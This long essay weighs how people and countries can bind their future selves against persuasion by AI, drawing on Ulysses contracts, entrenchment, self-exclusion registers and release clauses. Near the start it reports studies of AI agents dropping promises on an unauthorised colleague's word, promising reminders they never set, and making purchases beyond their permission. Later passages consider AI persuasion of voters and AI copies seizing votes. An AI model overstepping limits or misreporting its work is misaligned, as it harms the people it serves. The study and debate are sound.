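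The six models that Wei and colleagues tested often acted on a colleague's instructions about a promise owed to someone else. When no policy said who could cancel, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, and one of the larger Qwen models did so in 89%, mostly without asking the person who was owed it. When the person entitled to cancel had done so and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models did what the colleague said in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

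A paragraph stating who could cancel a promise helped the larger models. With it, gpt-6.1-sol almost never dropped a promise on the word of someone without the right to cancel it. A smaller model would acknowledge a cancellation from the right person but carry out the task anyway a few turns later, and the paragraph didn't prevent this. Having models keep a written ledger of their commitments helped more. For gpt-6-luna, which made both kinds of mistake, strict accuracy was 49% with the paragraph alone and 83% with the paragraph and a ledger.

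The scripted colleagues sent only a message or two and gave almost no reasons. Ana could argue for weeks with a digital mind's help, so 83% probably overstates how well such a model would hold out. Models also dropped some promises nobody had cancelled within about twenty further steps in the chat, while Ana's directive has to last for years.

A promise also achieves nothing unless the model arranges to keep it. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), models with a reminder tool sometimes promised users a reminder at nine in the morning but never set it. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details. If Ana asks an assistant to alert her sister about any large transfer, she should check that the alert exists.

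Even an assistant that remembers its instructions may misjudge how much they allow. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models standing instructions to shop for someone without asking more than necessary. Fifteen people, imagining themselves as the customer, marked the furthest step they would allow without confirmation. The models tended to go further. They bought items when the product information didn't resolve a concern the customer was known to have, sometimes after reporting that this information was missing.

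People drew the line in different places. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79%, better than any wording of the instruction that Shimizu and colleagues tried. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. Ana could teach an enforcer her limits by answering a few dozen questions about bills and transfers before she signs. She would need a separate set of questions for medical decisions, and her answers would describe the limits she had when she gave them.

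### An assistant that asks what has changed

When a later instruction conflicts with an earlier one, an AI enforcer could point out the conflict instead of obeying or refusing. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent*, imagines a chief financial officer who tells an AI agent to flag any supplier contract that would renew at more than 5% above the old price. At eleven one night, the same officer tells it to push one through. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the officer has asked for an override, and shows the officer the conflict.

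Schrage, drawing on Schelling, argues that an AI agent always acts for one of a person's selves against the others. By default, it acts for whichever self is typing. A perfectly loyal agent can therefore serve the wrong self, because an officer who is tired at midnight wants something different from what the same officer wanted when setting the rule.

Schrage's remedy is a charter of standing instructions, which the officer writes in a calm moment. Under it, the agent "may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier commitments. For important decisions, the agent must ask the officer which assumption, measure of success, constraint or trade-off has changed since the commitment. If nothing has changed, the agent must say so. The officer can still go ahead, since the charter expressly allows people to reconsider and reverse their decisions.

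This charter is milder than a Ulysses contract, because the later self makes the final decision. It would do little harm to someone who had legitimately changed their mind, since they would only have to explain the change. It would probably work well on the tired officer, who may have no answer at midnight and may think more clearly by morning. Ana would get past it easily. When she signed, she assumed that no machine could know her history better than her sister did, and she no longer believes that. If she couldn't think of an answer, the digital mind could suggest one.

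Schrage bases the charter's authority on how the person wrote it, without claiming that the calmer self is the true one. The person wrote it after reflection, explicitly, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to be judged by the results. Ana's request for a handover might meet most of these conditions too. Only the distance from temptation clearly favours her directive, and a critic could reply that she also had less experience when she wrote it.

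The charter would at least leave a useful record. Schrage suggests counting how often someone accepts an agent's recommendations unchanged. An officer who revises one recommendation in seventeen defers about 94% of the time, which could mean that the agent is well tuned or that the officer has stopped reading. Ana's sister couldn't tell which from the figure alone. But if Ana revised half of the digital mind's suggestions in the first month and almost none two years later, her sister would know it was time to ask why. Schrage reports no trial of the charter, so it is unclear whether people would still answer its questions carefully after the first few weeks.

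### What Ana could hand over

An AI system seems better suited to watching for triggers than to deciding what should follow. A system from a different company than the digital mind's could check Ana's requests against the $5,000 limit, start the 60-day wait and tell her sister the same day. It could also ask Ana what had changed and keep her answer with the reasons she gave when she signed. If it missed or misread a request, Ana's sister would still have most of the 60 days to find out, as long as the bank also told her about large transfers.

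The bank should hold the money. If its ordinary software won't release the money without a second signature, nobody can persuade it to make an exception, and Ana's protection doesn't depend on how a model weighs an old note against a new message. The sister, or the lawyer Ana has chosen, would provide the judgment the software lacks and could sign immediately in an emergency.

Ana should also have the system send her sister the full text of her request and her directive. If it sent a summary, the system would choose which of Ana's reasons her sister read.

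## Binding a society: constitutional entrenchment

Ana can keep her money in a bank that never talks with her digital mind. A country has more trouble finding such an outsider, because its voters, legislators and judges may all consult the same few systems. Suppose a country decides that no AI system may vote or hold public office. Its citizens fear that ten more years of daily conversation with these systems will make them want to drop the rule, whether or not dropping it is wise. An ordinary law would help little, because the first legislature to change its mind could repeal it. The citizens could instead entrench the rule, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law or forbidding any change to it.

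### How lawmakers make a rule hard to change

In *Ulises revisitado*, a self-critical essay on constitutions, Elster describes the main methods of entrenchment. Most countries require a supermajority to amend the constitution. France requires three-fifths of the votes in parliament, and many countries require two-thirds. One procedure in Bulgaria requires three-quarters of all members, in three votes on three different days. Other countries rely on delay. In Norway one parliament proposes an amendment and a later one adopts it, and in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it, so voters can replace their representatives in between. Another method is a referendum. Denmark combines these methods: two parliaments must approve the change, then a majority of those voting in a referendum, and that majority must be at least 40% of the electorate.

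How much protection a supermajority gives depends on how many people a persuader would have to win over. Take 1,000 voters, of whom 400 already want AI systems to vote:

| Support needed to change the rule | Opponents who must change sides | Voters who could later block a change back |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 101 of 600 (17%) | 500 |
| Two-thirds | 267 of 600 (45%) | 334 |
| Three-quarters | 350 of 600 (58%) | 251 |

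A two-thirds rule would force the systems to win over more than two and a half times as many people as a simple majority would. It would make change equally hard for an honest campaigner with good evidence. A further risk is that an entrenched rule protects whichever side won last, so the systems would need to win only once. As the last column shows, if they won the vote under a three-quarters rule, 251 voters could keep the result in place even if the other 749 regretted it.

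A delay between votes works better against persuasion that fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect of one conversation with AI faded within months, so a wait that spans an election would outlast most of it. But people who talk with these systems every day may be as persuaded at the second vote as they were at the first.

The strictest method is an unamendable clause. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in making laws, or the basic principles of human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule. India's constitution has no such clause, but since 1973 its Supreme Court has claimed the power to reject amendments that damage the constitution's "basic structure". Where courts lack this power, a large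 enough majority can override a ruling by amending the constitution, as Elster says Austria's parliament has done.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison, dated 6 September 1789, that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something without owning it, so the living may enjoy the earth but can't leave it to their successors burdened with debts and conditions.

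To work out how long a rule could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then calculated how long it would take for half the adults alive when a rule was adopted to die. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, he pictured a society with that many births a year. It would contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after that time.

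Jefferson expected critics to reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. Entrenchment deliberately makes repeal even harder.

James Madison disagreed. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, he replied to Jefferson that the living own the earth only in its natural state, and that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead are obliged to carry out the wishes that came with them. A government still controlled by humans might be one of those improvements, but only if the people who inherit it agree that it is better than the alternative.

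Jefferson's objection is weaker than it might seem against a rule about digital minds. If a whole country changed its mind in two years, as Ana did, most of the people bound by the rule would be the ones who had voted for it, and Rothwell reads Jefferson as allowing a generation to bind itself. Jefferson's method gives a longer term now that people live longer, probably around thirty years in a rich country. If digital minds ever counted as adult members of society, the method would stop working, because it ends a rule's term when half of the adults who made it have died, and that might never happen.

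### Whether a people can be Ulysses

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power today. He thinks Jefferson's picture of the dead restraining the living is incomplete. According to Kis's (2009) summary in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes argues that people need a procedure before they can decide anything together, and that if the procedure were open to challenge at every vote, the losers could always dispute it. Founders therefore help later generations by making the procedure hard to change. Holmes compares constitutional rules to rules of grammar, which make it possible for people to talk to one another.

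This is a good argument for having a settled rule about who may vote, and a humans-only electorate is one such rule. But the same argument would have supported limiting the vote to property-owning men, so it can't show who should be allowed to vote. It also doesn't support a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), since a legislature can function with or without such a ban.

Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999), which contains the best-known reply to Holmes, argues that Holmes is defending something other than precommitment. Choosing a procedure leaves every outcome open, whereas precommitment rules some out. Ulysses could justify ruling some out because he was clear-headed before the song and enchanted during it, but citizens disagree in good faith both before and after they commit. If 60% of a country opposes votes for AI in 2027 and 60% favours them in 2045,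 that shift alone gives no reason to treat the first majority as the country's true voice. Waldron accepts that crowds sometimes panic, but he thinks a delay would deal with that.

He also objects that judges, who would enforce the constitution, are unlike Ulysses's crew. The crew had one precise instruction, while judges have to interpret abstract principles, and they too disagree about them. If the constitution says that AI must not govern, and ministers sign whatever a system drafts for them, a judge will have to decide whether the system is governing. A narrower rule, such as "No AI system may cast a vote", would leave less room for disagreement, but it would still allow ministers to sign whatever the system drafts.

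A defender could answer that digital minds create the difference between earlier and later judgment that Waldron finds missing. That may be true, but it is a strong claim to make about a majority of one's fellow citizens when Ana's sister can't establish it about Ana. The defender would also have to assume that the voters of 2027 have better judgment than later voters, even though they have been talking with chatbots for several years themselves.

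Kis offers a better defence. He accepts Waldron's points about disagreement and interpretation, and he assumes that citizens are rational and public-spirited. He argues that they may still have reason to bind themselves to one procedure because it is more likely than another to reach correct decisions, a difference he calls epistemic asymmetry. For example, two votes several years apart give citizens more time to discover that a claim is false than a single referendum at the height of a campaign does. Kis adds that Waldron's objections to courts would also apply to elected parliaments, because representatives are few, often disagree with their voters and use their own judgment. On this view, the country could defend a slow procedure for giving AI political power without claiming that anyone's judgment was impaired, but it would be harder to defend a procedure that could never grant that power.

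### Elster's change of mind

Elster's conditions for self-binding fit an individual, such as a smoker, better than a country. In 1979 he suggested that voters used regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. By 2000 he called this a mistake, writing that obviously no electorate had ever done so. In *Ulises revisitado* he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too extreme but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

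Elster's example comes from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the assembly was meeting. The assembly prevailed, and its 1791 constitution barred the king from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in that decision. Elster also imagines a 51% majority that supports property rights and expects to become a minority soon. It could write its view into the constitution and require a 67% vote to remove it. A narrow legislative majority against votes for AI, noticing that younger voters disagree, could do the same and describe this as self-restraint.

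A person who binds himself can at least claim that one part of him plans for the whole. Elster denies that any group in a country has the same standing to plan for the whole society, because society has "neither an ego nor an id" (quoted in Rothwell).

He also came to doubt that constitutions bind at all. Someone who inherits a fortune can lock it away with an institution he doesn't control, but apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, there is no outside institution that can hold a society to its commitments. Binding a society too tightly may also backfire. Elster quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and wished he could have made it easy to change in an orderly way. Tocqueville compared the French to madmen who should not be tied up because the ropes might enrage them.

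Rothwell thinks this takes the ropes too literally. A constitution can't physically stop a legislator from violating it, but it can make other people treat a violation as serious, much as a smoker who has announced that she is quitting will hear about it if she smokes. That is a fair account of how constitutions work when they do. It also means that they work only as long as people care about violations, and digital minds could change whether they do.

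Elster still counts Hungary's 1989–90 decision to create a powerful constitutional court as real self-binding, because the assembly gave the court power to strike down parliament's own laws.

### How long entrenched rules last

Most constitutions are short-lived. The median one lasts nine years according to the publisher's description of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), but nineteen according to the University of Illinois's page on the same book. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years since 1789. A few very old constitutions pull the mean up, so the median is more likely nine. On either figure, about half or more are gone within the 19 years Jefferson would have allowed them. Countries may copy many old rules into a new constitution, though, so individual rules probably last longer than the documents that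 contain them.

Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in adopting them, if the text is specific and if it is fairly easy to amend. Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years by 2014, when only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had reached 100, according to The Local's report on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton. They credit its flexibility, and warn that people will replace a constitution that can't adjust. A country that makes its rule about AI too rigid therefore risks losing the rule along with the rest of the constitution.

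Unamendable clauses have nevertheless become more common. In the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai's survey of the world's constitutions, fewer than a fifth of those adopted before 1945 contained one, against more than half of those adopted since 1989. Roznai (2014) points out that most of these clauses don't protect themselves from amendment, so in practice a parliament could delete the clause that forbids a change and then make the change. Germany's Article 79(3) doesn't explicitly protect itself either, although most German constitutional lawyers hold that it is implicitly protected.

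### Presidents who stayed

These figures include wars and coups as well as ordinary changes of mind. Presidential term limits are a closer test, because the leader they restrain can spend years shaping public opinion to get them removed. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* describes them as precommitments by which a country limits its own ability to keep a popular leader.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, traced the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. In a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced in Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, they report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay. Two-thirds of those who tried succeeded, so about 22% of the presidents who reached the end of their term overstayed.

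The term limits look fairly strong if we count every president who left on time, some of whom may have been deterred from trying to stay. When presidents did try, the limits stopped them only a third of the time. Presidents presumably try when they expect to succeed, so the limits might have stopped a larger share of a random sample of presidents.

Most of the evaders avoided openly breaking the law by amending the constitution or sometimes replacing it. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts seldom stopped these attempts and mostly approved them, and suggest that broad resistance movements might do more than courts to enforce the limits.

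That is discouraging for a country worried about digital minds. A president who wants a third term has to deal with crowds who oppose him. But if AI systems had changed what most people wanted, crowds might demand the amendment instead of opposing it. Ana might join them, because she trusts a digital mind with her savings and may see no harm in giving it a seat on the city council.

The comparison is still loose. A president has police, public money and often a say in who becomes a judge, and a digital mind may have none of these. But it can talk privately with each voter, which no president has ever been able to do. AI systems also differ, and may not all want the same thing or want political power at all. Their developers might benefit if the public grew fond of them, though, and could press for the change even if no system did.

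Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest reducing the pressure by making presidents leave office for a while instead of barring them for life. Presidents are more likely to obey a temporary limit because they can hope to return, and their rivals have a chance to grow stronger in the meantime. Similarly, if AI systems were kept out of office for fifteen years, opponents of the rule might have a reason to wait rather than attack the constitution itself, as they would have reason to do under a permanent ban.

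### The Corwin Amendment

Americans once came close to using entrenchment to protect slavery permanently. In early 1861, after seven southern states had left the Union, Congress passed a constitutional amendment named after Thomas Corwin, an Ohio congressman, with at least two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. It would have forbidden any later amendment that gave Congress power to abolish or interfere with slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express, and irrevocable".

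Only a handful of states ratified the Corwin Amendment before the Civil War made it moot, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If enough states had ratified Corwin first, abolitionists would have had to get round it. It didn't forbid its own repeal, which is the gap Roznai found in unamendable clauses, so they might have lawfully repealed it and then abolished slavery.

The original Constitution had already done something similar for a limited time. It stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed.

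The Corwin Amendment would have bound enslaved people most tightly, but it was not self-binding on their part because they had no vote in Congress or in the states. Its supporters followed good procedure, including the supermajorities that are supposed to screen out hasty decisions, and many of them wanted to prevent a war. A rule about digital minds could likewise pass every test of procedure and still do great harm to those it excludes, if they can be harmed at all.

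### Which rules about AI are entrenched

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't depend on consciousness. At least three American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. An Ohio legislator's 2025 bill would go further, declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marriage.

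None of these state laws is entrenched, so a later legislature can repeal them with an ordinary bill, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and normally the governor's signature. The laws also don't limit a digital mind's influence over people. Ana's digital mind can't open a bank account in Utah, but Ana can still make whatever payments it tells her to make from her own account.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, hasn't become law. As *Reason* described it that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a federal department for it. If Congress passed it, a later Congress could repeal it like any other statute. In practice, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but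 that is the Senate's own rule and a majority can change it.

An international agreement could supply the outside enforcer that Elster thought societies lacked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Officials would track the specialised chips that training requires, inspect data centres and interview researchers. Countries that refused would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

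Each of the two leading powers would have a reason to hold the other to the agreement, and might also accept the restraint for its benefits. Holmes (2012) observes in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that governments bind themselves to repay loans so that lenders will offer them cheap credit. A government might similarly accept inspections so that its rival stops racing.

The proposal is deliberately easier to change than it looks, though. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in modifying it so that it can respond quickly. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. The United States and China could loosen the limits by agreeing with each other, while for countries such as Brazil or Kenya the limits would be close to entrenched. American law would help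 only modestly to entrench the agreement. Joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without any vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| State laws denying AI personhood | Passed in at least three states | An ordinary state law |
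| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill in Congress | If passed, an ordinary federal law |
| Halt agreement of Scher and colleagues | A proposal | If adopted, a decision by its leading members, or a breach at the risk of sanctions |

The halt would preserve access to existing AI applications, and the chatbots that changed people's preferences in the trials were ordinary ones from 2024 and 2025. A country could therefore prevent superintelligence from being built while existing systems kept talking to its voters, including about whether the halt was still worthwhile.

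### The case on behalf of digital minds

A country that entrenches the exclusion of AI binds its future voters, and it may also bind beings who had no part in the decision and could have a great deal at stake. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought it more likely than not that conscious computer systems would exist by 2100. Even a much lower chance would be troubling for a clause that can never be changed, because it would settle whether to exclude AI while nobody knows how to tell if a machine can suffer.

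Entrenchment can also make it harder to find out whether the rule is mistaken. In 2022 New York's highest court voted five to two against freeing an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo, but the judges had to hear the argument, and the two dissenters wrote long opinions that later courts can draw on. Under a law like Utah's, a judge would probably dismiss a similar petition for an AI system without considering its merits. Researchers and lawyers would have less reason to gather evidence that no court could use. If the public came to oppose the rule anyway, its defenders could dismiss the new majority as a product of the influence they had predicted.

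Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that people may grow more sympathetic without learning anything. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner alone made AI seem more conscious, so a country might be persuaded to grant rights to machines that feel nothing. But a cold manner may make people too sceptical, and a company that profits from unpaid digital labour would have an incentive to sell cold models. The trial is a reason to distrust changes of opinion in either direction, as well as the opinions people held when they wrote the rule.

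The objection is strongest against constitutional rules that deny digital minds protection. Utah refuses legal personhood to animals but still punishes people who torture them, so a legislature can forbid cruelty to digital minds without letting them own land or vote. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, the law would have caused some needless trouble, and people could repeal it. But if a constitution blocked the law and the machines did suffer, a developer could copy one of them a million times before anyone could amend the constitution.

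Political power is different because a mistake could be hard to reverse. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, whoever ran the copies could soon control more votes than the human electorate, and the new majority could refuse to give the power back. This is a reason to require that any amendment letting AI systems vote or hold office be approved more than once, some years apart, but it doesn't justify an unamendable clause. Sweden's method, in which two successive parliaments must approve an amendment with an election between them, would give people time to discover deception and still let them act on what they learned.

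Even that compromise would harm digital minds, if they have interests at all. Groups without a vote have usually had to rely on the goodwill of those who had one, and have often fared badly. A conscious system that waited through two parliaments for a say in its own treatment would have a real grievance. The country could reduce the harm by letting people bring evidence about digital minds to its courts from the start, and by letting a simple majority pass laws against cruelty.

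## Writing the release clause

Sweden's method sets out how a country's rule can end, but Ana's directive still doesn't specify how she could cancel it. If she only had to tell her sister that she had changed her mind, the directive would fail on the day she needed it. But if she could never cancel it, it would bind her even after a legitimate change of mind.

A release clause therefore has to require something beyond Ana's word, such as a delay or another person's agreement. A digital mind that talks to her every day can work to influence almost any condition in the clause, and it may have years to do so.

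### How courts treat a change of mind

Contract law usually doesn't release people from agreements they regret. Someone who signs a lease and then dislikes the flat still owes the rent. Matsumura (2014) points out in *Binding Future Selves* that even an outside event excuses a party only if nobody could have foreseen it. Ana foresaw her current change of mind and wrote a document about it.

American courts have made an exception for some agreements between people in intimate relationships. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case from 2000, a couple having fertility treatment had signed forms that gave the wife their frozen embryos if they separated. They had twins, and when they later divorced, the wife asked for the four remaining embryos. The husband objected. The court found that the forms weren't a binding agreement between the couple. It added that it wouldn't have enforced even a clear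 agreement that made someone a parent against their will.

Matsumura calls this the "different selves" rationale and objects that it gives no reason to favor the later self. The husband's promise and his refusal both concerned whether to have more children, so they were equally personal. Matsumura also thinks people need to be able to commit their future selves for their lives to be coherent over time.

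This is a fair criticism of the courts, but it has little bearing on Ana's directive. The wife had counted on the agreement and lost the embryos. If Ana is released, her sister mostly loses a job she was doing as a favour.

In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi defends changing one's mind as a sign that a person is still thinking. Other people see only the new behaviour, so the change looks sudden to them even if the reasons built up over years. Ana's sister may therefore be wrong to blame last Tuesday's conversation.

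Bagchi also gives a reason to doubt that people write good release terms for themselves. The philosopher Dori Kimel had suggested that people can make promises less burdensome by hedging, for example by promising only to try. Bagchi replies that the earlier self decides whether to hedge, and someone with no doubts won't bother. The people most likely to write a harsh release clause are therefore the ones who can't imagine needing it. Still, the clause can't release them whenever they change their minds, because then they wouldn't have promised anything. Before Ana signs, she could show her release clause to a friend who is happy with a digital mind and ask what seems unfair.

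### Delays on the gun registers

Some Americans already have an arrangement of this kind with their state under "Donna's Law", which lets people flag themselves in the background-check system so that they can't buy a gun. The law is named after Donna Nathan, a New Orleans woman with bipolar disorder who bought a gun and killed herself in 2018, after her third voluntary hospital stay that year. Five states have passed a version. Cooke reports in *Colorado's 'do not sell' firearms registry on pace to go live* that the newest register should open by the end of 2026.

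People can leave these voluntary firearm registers without giving a reason, but they have to wait. The Washington State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights* lets them apply to leave after seven days, and the state police then have up to seven more days to remove them. Utah's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, offers a listing that expires after 180 days and an indefinite one. People can ask to leave the first after 30 days and the second after 90, and removal takes another three business days. The Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020) keeps people listed for 21 days after they ask to leave, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Firearms Waiver* (2025) keeps them listed for 30.

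These rules have quite different effects on a newcomer and on someone who signed up long ago:

| Register | Wait for someone who joined today | Wait for someone who joined two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 7 to 14 days | Up to 7 days |
| Utah, 180-day list | 30 days and 3 business days | 3 business days, if still renewing |
| Utah, indefinite list | 90 days and 3 business days | 3 business days |
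| Virginia | 21 days | 21 days |
| Colorado | 30 days | 30 days |

Utah's long initial wait helps a person who signs up during a bad month, but not one who signed up two years ago and becomes ill tonight. Virginia and Colorado start the delay when the person asks to leave, so its length doesn't depend on when they signed up. Ana needs this kind of delay.

Ulrich and Devaney (2025) explain in *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* that suicidal impulses tend to subside fairly quickly, so a few weeks may be enough for the registers. But a digital mind can keep talking to Ana throughout any delay, so waiting protects her from little more than a passing mood or a hurried sales pitch.

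Utah also makes people hand in the removal form themselves at a law enforcement agency, which checks their identity. A similar rule would prevent a digital mind from filing Ana's request for her, though it could still arrange her trip to the agency.

Few people have tested these delays. The Trace (2024) found that 132 people had signed up in Washington, Utah and Virginia, and 13 of them had later left. Yet in a 2016 survey of 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama, described in The Trace (2020), about 46% said they would be willing to join such a list. Many people may not know the registers exist. Ulrich and Devaney cite a study in which over 90% of the Virginia psychiatrists who responded were unaware of their state's list, though over 80% thought it was a useful tool. The effort of signing up matters too, since Washington's registrations rose by more than half once people could sign up online.

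### Gambling bans and the ways round them

Far more people have banned themselves from gambling. Sweden's government-run *Spelpaus* shuts a person out of all licensed gambling sites and the state casinos at once. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, Håkansson and Komzia (2023) surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had used *Spelpaus*, about 49% had gambled during their ban, mostly at online casinos. An earlier survey of more regular online gamblers found 38%. The ban doesn't cover foreign sites without a Swedish licence.

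Australia's equivalent seems better at keeping people to their bans. ACMA, the country's communications regulator, reports in *BetStop* (2026) that 65,430 people had registered by the end of June 2026 and 40,160 still had active bans. AAP News reports that almost 40% of registrants choose a lifetime ban and that only 2% end theirs early. Most also said their mental health had improved.

But people who can bet on a foreign site don't need to cancel the ban. If few people cancel early, they may be glad of the ban, or they may have found a way round it.

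Ana can also get around her directive by typing whatever the digital mind recommends into her own bank's website, without ever requesting a handover. Two years without a request therefore wouldn't prove to her sister that the directive is working.

### Expiry dates and approval

A fixed expiry date frees people from a choice they have outgrown without anyone having to judge their reasons. Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. But an influencer can get around the contract by waiting for it to expire.

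Gamblers who ban themselves from Massachusetts casinos choose a term of one, three or five years, but the ban continues after that until they ask to end it and complete an exit interview. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13% formally ended their ban when the term expired, and that a third of those later signed up again. Extending the ban by default protects gamblers who forget the date, but it also keeps out people who have good reason to end the ban and never get round to the interview.

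Strict terms can put people off signing. Gamblers interviewed for the German study *'We are not the ones to blame'* tended to find a one-year ban too short for someone with a serious problem. One wanted a lifelong ban that he might somehow be able to reverse. But interviewees also thought impossible barriers to release were a reason so few people signed up.

Other schemes require someone else's approval or advice. Australians with a lifetime ban can cancel it after three months if they have talked to a counsellor or health professional, according to The Daily Aus' *Online gambling sites found to have breached BetStop rules*. Kraus and colleagues found that gamblers in the state of Victoria who wanted to end a ban on gaming machines early had to attend an interview and bring written evidence of counselling. In Germany, the venue that held the ban decided whether to lift it. Kraus and colleagues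 cite an estimate that about 60% of gambling revenue comes from problem gamblers, so venues seem very poorly placed to make that decision.

An independent approver can catch a request that only the person making it finds convincing. But a digital mind could coach Ana for the interview or influence the approver, who may use the same system. It could also persuade Ana to appoint a more obliging approver before she makes the request. A panel of three would be harder to persuade, unless all three members consulted the same system.

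Washington and Colorado have a gentler version. People who join can name a contact, such as a relative, and the state will tell that contact if they apply to leave. The contact can't stop them, but can phone and ask what has happened.

The months after release can also be risky. Swedish gamblers interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once a ban ended. In 2026 the Australian parliament passed a rule against marketing inducements directly to people in the three months after they leave the register (Australian Government, 2026). For Ana, this suggests that a handover should start small.

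### Asking again

Requiring a person to repeat a request for release screens out passing moods. Suppose a man has a 30% chance of wanting release in any given month, regardless of how he felt the month before. If he has to ask in three consecutive months, any one attempt has a 2.7% chance of succeeding. But if he can start again whenever he fails, his chance of succeeding within a year is about 19%. A release clause should therefore limit how often a person can start a new attempt.

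Now suppose a woman has a 95% chance of wanting release each month. Her chance of succeeding on a single attempt is 86%, whether a digital mind manipulated her into wanting release or she thought it through alone. Repetition tests only how steady a preference is, and a patient influencer can make a preference very steady.

Asking Ana after a month away from the digital mind would remove some of its short-lived effects. But the digital mind could warn her beforehand that she would be miserable, and it might well be right if the bills pile up and her sister takes four days to answer a message. By the end, Ana may want the system back mainly because nobody has done the paperwork. The Parkinson's patient had a similar difficulty because he had to choose while he couldn't leave his bed. Ana could make the test fairer by arranging other help for the month.

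She could also ask for a partial release. If the digital mind took over her electricity bill before her savings, a mistake would cost her less, and she would learn how well it did the job. But a patient influencer would be happy to start small, and a series of small requests, each sensible after the one before, could add up to a handover that she would have refused if anyone had proposed it all at once. She therefore needs a limit on how much she can hand over in total through partial releases.

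### When a ban on superintelligence would end

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, has a release clause for a whole society. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it isn't a ban in the usual sense and merely requires adequate safety measures.

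Requiring public buy-in protects people's right to decide, but the requirement can be met regardless of how they came to agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found existing AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters. If these systems spoke favorably of superintelligence for ten years, they might produce the buy-in that would end the prohibition.

Requiring scientific consensus as well makes this harder, but the two conditions are not fully independent. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Many of them would presumably accept it once scientists did agree. Scientists may use the same AI systems as the public, and some work for the companies that build them. Anyone who could win them over would already be some way towards winning over the public.

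The prohibition could also last too long. If scientists learned to build superintelligence safely, a campaign that frightened the public could delay public support for years, and so delay any medicines the technology might produce.

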